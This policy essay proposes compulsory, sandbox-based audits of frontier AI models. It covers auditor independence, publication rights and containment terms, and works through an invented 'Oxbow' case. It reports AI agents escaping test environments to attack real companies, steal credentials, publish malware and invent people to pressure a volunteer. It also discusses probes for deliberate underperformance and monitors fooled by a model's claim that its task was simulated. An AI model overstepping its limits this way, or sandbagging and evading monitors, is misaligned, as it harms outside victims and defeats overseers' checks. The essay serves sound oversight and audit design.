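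The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the White House accord's approach, in which developers choose their own auditors without government licences, arguing that it avoids the usual problems of licensing and adapts more easily to changing technology. But it notes that the accord does not specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust". Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom proposed government-licensed verification organisations, told CNBC that without public oversight auditors might begin "rubber-stamping" to keep clients.

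Freedman's concern is more serious for mandatory audits, because a company that must buy an audit has an incentive to look for an easy one. Licensing could still do harm if it required particular tests that soon became obsolete, or if only a few large firms could afford a licence. Regulators could license auditors based on their skill, security and independence, and let them choose their own methods.

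Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. This would reduce the risk that an auditor goes easy on a former colleague or a future employer, but it would also shrink an already small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's frontier law, illustrates how often experts change jobs. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another a California state agency, and one of its advisers OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold.

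Somebody must also inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Inspectors could repeat a sample of an auditor's tests and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion.

Such a body would be vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the PCAOB narrowly escaped abolition, and its chair resigned at the request of the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB also postponed a new rule on audit quality by a year, according to Brattle Group's *Brattle Report* (2025). A body funded by its own levy would be harder to weaken than one that depends on a yearly budget, though a legislature could still abolish it.

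Even these rules cannot make a developer take an audit seriously. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Auditors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan believes strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both may be right, since a detailed law can prevent a superficial audit without persuading the company to look for problems beyond what the law requires.

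### Who decides what the public reads?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

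Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. Its normal practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

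One proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to keep trade secrets from reaching competitors. If the ban applied to whole auditing firms, each firm could do fewer audits and would depend more on a single client, which the independence rules are meant to prevent.

Redaction is harder to settle because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. If an auditor finds that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, the developer may want to keep the method secret, but other developers need to know about it to avoid it.

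Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. The developer could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but the auditor would decide the conclusion. A mandatory scheme could also let the developer propose redactions and have an independent party settle any disputes over them. The public version should always include the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and any refusal of access.

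### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to answer questions. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

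Korbak said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation and that talking to METR was his job, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. Balesni also linked his dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

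OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and said it would keep working with outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

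The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The two may describe some of the same conduct, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something without permission. Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share, and neither is public.

The dispute could still make employees elsewhere more cautious. The rules for a compulsory audit should therefore specify in advance what staff may tell the auditor, through which channel, and who can quickly settle doubtful cases. Employees could then answer within those limits without guessing whether an honest answer will get them fired. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

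### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Red-teamers need protection because their work can look like an attack. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, and laws against computer misuse can apply to people who enter systems without permission. An auditor with a contract can get written permission, but an independent researcher who finds the same weakness uninvited may lose her account or be sued.

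Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which are rules that protect testers from specified legal consequences if they act in good faith and follow established practices. A safe harbour might protect somebody who gets past a model's filters, keeps the dangerous output private and reports the weakness to the developer, but it should not protect somebody who uses the weakness to steal customers' data.

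Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving a gap in liability. Suppose an agent escapes an auditor's test environment and damages a hospital's computers. If the safe harbour fully protected the auditor and the developer blamed the auditor's set-up, the hospital might have nobody to claim compensation from. The risk is realistic enough that METR searched its past evaluations for agents that had hacked outsiders. By the end of August 2026, an initial scan had found no evidence that any had. A law could protect careful testers from punishment for breaking a model's safeguards but require them to insure against damage to others.

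The AI Act's sandbox rules do not solve this problem, because they protect the company developing the system from fines, not the auditor. A safe harbour against lawsuits would not stop a developer from quietly declining to invite a critical auditor back. More than 200 researchers have asked in a public letter for protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. A legal right to return would be the most useful protection for an auditor whose main worry is losing access.

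## How could a sandbox make these audits compulsory?

A sandbox's rules bind only the developers that join it. To make the audits compulsory, a legislature would have to require them of every frontier developer and let developers use a sandbox to comply. The law would specify who is audited, what auditors can access and what happens after a failed audit. The sandbox plan would set the tests, so that regulators could change them as methods improve. The scheme would also need strict containment requirements, because in 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations during safety tests. No country has passed such a law.

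### Which models, and under what law

Developers need to be able to check for themselves whether a model must be audited. The easiest test is computing power, since a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The rules could presume that a model needs an audit if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. This would miss a model that reached the same ability with less computing, so the regulator should also be able to designate any model whose performance is no more than about a year behind the best.

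The duty should begin before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about a test that went wrong in July, concludes that harm can also come from capable agents working inside a laboratory. The sandbox could require a short containment check before a developer lets a new model run unattended on its own systems, and the full audit before the developer sells the model.

The lightest legal requirement would be a term in the sandbox plan. An authority could reject any plan that left out red-teaming and an examination of the model's internals. The European Commission's draft sandbox rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), would let an authority suspend a participant that breached the plan's conditions, though the developer could continue its work outside the sandbox. The Commission adopted an altered version of the draft a year later.

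Protection from fines is a slightly stronger incentive. It already depends on following the plan, so a developer that agreed to an audit and then obstructed it would risk losing the protection. The incentive is weak, however, if the protection doesn't cover fines over the underlying model.

Only a statutory duty can make a developer undergo an audit it doesn't want. The law could let developers meet that duty through either a standard audit or a sandbox audit with tests at least as demanding. Some developers would choose the sandbox because they could argue for tests that suited their model and agree on fixes before the authority reached a decision. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to do this, because the Act's sandboxes cover AI systems, while its duties for frontier AI apply to models. The Commission's existing power to evaluate models is no substitute, because the Commission can use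 it only when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk.

A government that can't pass such a law could start with its own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, with the strongest ones for health and defence. These requirements wouldn't apply to a developer that sells nothing to governments.

### What the developer has to claim

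The developer first writes down its claims about the model and the evidence for each. It also hands over the results of its own tests (including any it abandoned), a list of the tools and permissions that customers will get, and a record of every test or detector it used in training. Auditors need that record to choose methods that the model hasn't been trained against.

Each claim then needs an audit that could show it to be false.

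| Developer's claim | Audit that can test it | Least access needed | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into a defended network | Red-teaming with safeguards off, then brief retraining | A version without filters; a retraining service | This team did or did not bring out the skill with this budget |
| Safeguards stop customers from misusing the product | Red-teaming with safeguards on | Queries to the version for sale | Getting past them took this much effort, or more than the team had |
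| The model stays within its instructions | Simulated jobs that tempt it to overstep | Queries with tools; the model's written reasoning | The rate of violations in such jobs is probably below a stated limit |
| The model isn't failing tests on purpose | A probe, followed by steering and retraining | Activations, the power to alter them, and a retraining service | The methods found signs or did not, and caught this share of planted cases |
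| Good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a test | Repeat the test with signs of recognition suppressed | Activations and the power to alter them | Behaviour changed or did not under this method |
| Training did not reward cheating | Review of training tasks and records | Training data, logs and staff | The sample did or did not contain such tasks |
| Internal monitoring catches misconduct | Planted attacks on the monitoring system | The monitoring system and its alerts | It caught these attacks and missed those |
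| The model on sale is the one tested | Comparison of digital fingerprints | Supervised access to the weights | The two matched on this date |

A developer could withdraw a claim it has no evidence for, but it should not be able to leave out an awkward subject. The law would therefore list the subjects every developer must address, and let auditors add claims if they find a risk the developer missed.

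### An illustration: eleven weeks at Oxbow

Oxbow is an invented company, and every figure in its case is made up. It has trained a model to write and run code. It claims that the model can't break into a well-defended network, stays within its instructions, and isn't hiding any skill.

The sandbox plan gives five auditors a version of the model without filters, the model's written reasoning, and access to its activations through Oxbow's server. They also get a service that retrains temporary copies of the model, Oxbow's internal test reports, and interviews with any employee who worked on the model. Oxbow keeps the weights. This is roughly Charnock and colleagues' deepest access level, plus the interviews.

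| Week | Work | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Oxbow submits its claims and records; auditors record the fingerprint of the weights and check the test environment | 50 supervised attempts by the model to escape |
| 3–6 | Red-teaming with safeguards off | 40 break-in tasks; 300 different jobs that tempt the model to overstep |
| 5–7 | Examination of internals | 400 failures with a known cause, then the failures on the break-in tasks |
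| 8–9 | Oxbow makes repairs | None |
| 10 | Retest | 300 new jobs |
| 11 | Oxbow corrects factual errors in the report; the authority decides | None |

The plan sets two pass marks in advance. The model may complete no more than 2 of the 40 break-in tasks, even after brief retraining. The auditors must also be 95% confident that it oversteps in fewer than 1% of jobs like those in the test, which requires 300 runs without a violation.

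In the first round, the model oversteps in 4 of the 300 jobs and fails. Oxbow retrains it and blocks network addresses that aren't part of the task. The repaired model then completes 300 new jobs without a violation, which meets the pass mark. The improvement could be luck, since four violations scattered at random over 600 jobs would all fall in the first 300 about 6% of the time. But the pass mark applies to the repaired model regardless of why it improved.

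Oxbow can't keep retesting until it gets a clean result. A model that oversteps in exactly 1% of jobs has a 5% chance of passing one retest of this size and a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. The plan therefore allows a single retest and requires a larger sample for any further attempt.

The model fails all 40 break-in tasks, which supports the first claim. The third claim is harder to test. The auditors train a probe to distinguish deliberate failures from genuine ones, then check it on 200 failures by copies of the model trained to underperform and 200 failures on impossible tasks. The probe catches 160 of the deliberate failures and wrongly flags 20 of the genuine ones. On the break-in tasks, it flags 7 of the 40 failures as deliberate.

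An honest model would produce about four flags and, if the probe's mistakes are independent, seven or more about 10% of the time, so the result is a little suspicious. The auditors remove the activation pattern that the probe detects, and the model still fails all 40 tasks. They retrain a copy on 200 solved exercises, and the copy completes one task. Either the model has no hidden skill, or it has one that these methods could not bring out.

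The authority records the first two claims as supported under the test conditions and the third as unresolved. It has no grounds to withhold the release, because auditors with far more access than any customer could barely get the model to break in. The model might still use a hidden skill on its own initiative, so the authority requires Oxbow to monitor the model's network activity and bar it from running unattended on sensitive systems. The auditors return within three months with a different method.

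If the model had completed three of the tasks once the pattern was gone, the first claim would have failed, and Oxbow would have had to repair the model or add safeguards and resubmit it. The authority should be able to block the release if the developer can't repair a clear and dangerous failure.

### Why the law shouldn't set a pass mark for the probe

If the law had allowed at most five flags in 40, Oxbow would have failed, and so would about one honest model in five, given the probe's rate of false alarms. Oxbow's quickest fix would have been to train the model until the flags stopped, which might have taught it to hide the evidence.

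An investigation by Anthropic shows how little a score would capture. After three Claude models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers then edited the transcripts and reran the models, asked them follow-up questions, and read their activations. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its first judgement and called the behaviour misaligned.

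The activations "weakly" suggested that Claude Mythos 5's statements sometimes did not match its internal state. One of the tools describes activations in sentences but can produce false descriptions, and the other gives scores only for single words. Anthropic's researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they have more experience interpreting them. A regulator would still have wanted to see the evidence from the activations, even though no pass mark could have produced a verdict from it.

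The law should therefore require the developer to provide the listed access and the auditors to report their findings. The report would include every suspicious result and how well the methods have detected planted behaviour. The law would penalise hiding a suspicious result, but not the result itself.

Developers might give auditors access, read the report and change nothing. To prevent this, a suspicious interpretability result should trigger compulsory steering and retraining tests, because a pass mark is easier to defend for those tests than for the interpretability result itself.

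### Tests that reached real organisations

A compulsory audit would require developers to repeatedly run their most capable models, with safeguards off, on tasks that reward persistence. Running models this way harmed third parties several times in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in environments run by Irregular, a company that builds them for AI developers. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used stolen credentials to get into a security firm's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into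 one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, then tried eight times to leave the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Unable to leave, it broke into an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information.

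OpenAI and Meta have also reported that models reached outside systems during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at an unnamed company.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which suggests that neither company had clear responsibility for checking it. Nobody monitored the runs closely enough to stop them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

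Irregular's own account also drew criticism. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the account gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the repairs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said outside readers could not check any of its claims.

AISI's case was different because its staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. They ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the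 volunteer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI contained the incident within an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its investigation found no resulting harm and identified several causes besides the open connection. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

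### Terms for isolation, monitoring and stopping

After these incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). A sandbox plan could make most of these practices binding.

The test environment should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The plan should name one person who checks this before every run and signs the result. If a task needs software from the internet, testers can copy it in beforehand. Any exception should require the authority's written consent for that task.

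Before the audit starts, testers should have the model search for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report any it finds. This matters even without an internet connection. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Testers should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution and let the model give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to leave eight times, and it might have done no damage if one of those attempts had worked.

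Every prompt should state what is in scope as an order, not a description of the environment. If the connection is misconfigured, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "you have no internet access" becomes false and may convince the model that real systems are simulated. Instructions are still a poor substitute for a technical barrier. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%.

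Monitoring should be live, block suspicious commands before they run, and cover network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor treated it that way too. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught all the behaviours, but the company built them after seeing the incidents.

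The auditor, the developer and the authority should each be able to stop a run on its own, but only the authority should be able to end the audit. Otherwise a developer could end an audit whenever the results looked bad by citing a containment fault. After a stop, the clock would pause, the testers would repair the environment, and the audit would resume.

Testers also need complete records. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the group of runs that contained the January incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. A plan could require testers to keep a list of every run, with its network logs, for two years. It could also require them to tell anyone affected within 24 hours of finding an intrusion, and to give the authority a report listing the number of incidents, their dates, the systems involved and the person responsible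 for each repair.

### Who pays when a test escapes?

Someone harmed by a test that escapes its environment never agreed to take part, and may be unable to tell whether the developer, the auditor or the company that built the environment made the mistake. The law could let the victim claim the full loss from any of them. Those three would then divide the cost according to who controlled the barrier that failed, which the signed checks would help to show.

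If testing harms outsiders, the participant should lose its protection from fines unless it followed every containment term. No sandbox can protect a company completely, because the victim may be in a country whose authorities never agreed to it. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate. Even after the incidents of 2026, it is unclear who, if anyone, would be guilty when a model attacks somebody against its testers' wishes.

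Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell the cover, and some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly. If insurers withdraw, developers could pay into a common fund instead.

### What reopens an audit

An audit describes one version of a model at one time. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include its assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep reviews, reviews after major events, and continuous automated checks.

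Repeating the whole audit after every change would be wasteful. Suppose Oxbow gives its model a web browser four months after release. The auditors never tested the model with a browser, so their finding that it stays within its instructions would lapse, but the comparison of fingerprints would still be valid.

| Change | What the auditors repeat |
|---|---|
| A small update to the weights | An automated sample of every test |
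| Substantial further training | The full audit |
| New tools, permissions or internet access | Tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, and of containment |
| Weaker or different safeguards | Red-teaming with safeguards on |
| A serious incident or theft of the weights | Every claim that the event puts in doubt |
| A new method that brings out more skill in similar models | Tests of dangerous skills |
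| Twelve months without any of these | A review of the assumptions, then whatever has gone out of date |

The developer would have to report such changes before making them, or within a day if they were outside its control. The last two rows cover models that haven't changed. AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its tests, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

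### Cost and delay

An audit like Oxbow's would probably cost around $1 million, if the estimates by Brundage and colleagues for audits of moderate depth are about right. That is 0.2% of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold. The cost would be a greater burden for a small laboratory with a frontier model, but a fund paid for by the whole industry could cover part of it. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, repeats a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. This is a good reason to limit the scheme to a handful of models.

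Delay costs a developer much more than the fees do. If a model would earn €10 million a week, waiting eleven weeks would cost €110 million. But the first seven weeks of Oxbow's schedule can overlap with the developer's own final tests, which reduces the delay to four weeks and the cost to €40 million. A developer that needed no repairs would wait about a week.

The longer delays may come from a shortage of auditors. The law should set a deadline for the authority and pause it only for delays by the developer or a containment fault. If the authority missed the deadline and had not found a serious failure, the developer could release the model under the safeguards in its plan while the audit continued. This carries some risk, but otherwise an understaffed authority could block a model without giving a reason.

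Poor containment also causes delay. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents and resumed them only after the new practices were in place.

### Keeping dangerous findings private

A leaked red-team report would help attackers. One of the attempts on METR's systems in 2026 used a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, and METR calls that attempt a near miss.

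The plan could put working attacks in a sealed annex, separate from the confidential report. Only named people would read it, on computers without a network connection. The authority could warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

The Commission's draft sandbox rules would let an authority publish key findings that contain no confidential information, and presume that it may disclose anything not marked as confidential in the plan. Attack methods should therefore be marked as confidential from the start, but the developer shouldn't be able to mark the audit's conclusion that way.

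A recent case shows why the plan should include publication rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the public got the full review only because Anthropic allowed it, and a less willing developer under a compulsory scheme might not.

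Newer agreements give outside evaluators more access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems much as staff do. For METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week period, with a possible extension, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. A law could require terms like these as a minimum.

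### Stopping developers from training to the test

Developers need to learn what an audit found so they can fix the problems. But a developer that trains on the auditors' exact tasks may fix only those tasks, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Anthropic found a similar kind of accident in its own training. It tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide it, but some training runs had done so by mistake.

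The auditors could write twice as many tasks as they need and divide them at random. After the first round, the developer would receive the failures from one half, with enough detail to make repairs. The other half would stay sealed until the retest. If the model then passed the first half but failed tasks in the sealed half, the auditors would know that the repair was too narrow. With 300 tasks in each half, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce no failures in the first half and nine in the sealed half.

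The developer could likewise learn that the auditors had used a probe to look for deliberate underperformance, but not which examples they had trained it on. An independent party would hold the logs of the auditors' queries. Auditors would retire any task that leaked, and could put a unique string of characters in each task so that a search of the training data would reveal a copy.

A developer can't easily challenge a secret test. The law could require the authority to publish the criteria and some sample tasks, as exam boards do, and to let an independent expert inspect the secret tasks if the developer disputed a result.

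Even sealed tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release testing did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do, and Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real. It has since added one. The auditors at Oxbow should therefore have part of their four weeks of red-teaming without set tasks, so they can try whatever the plan left out.
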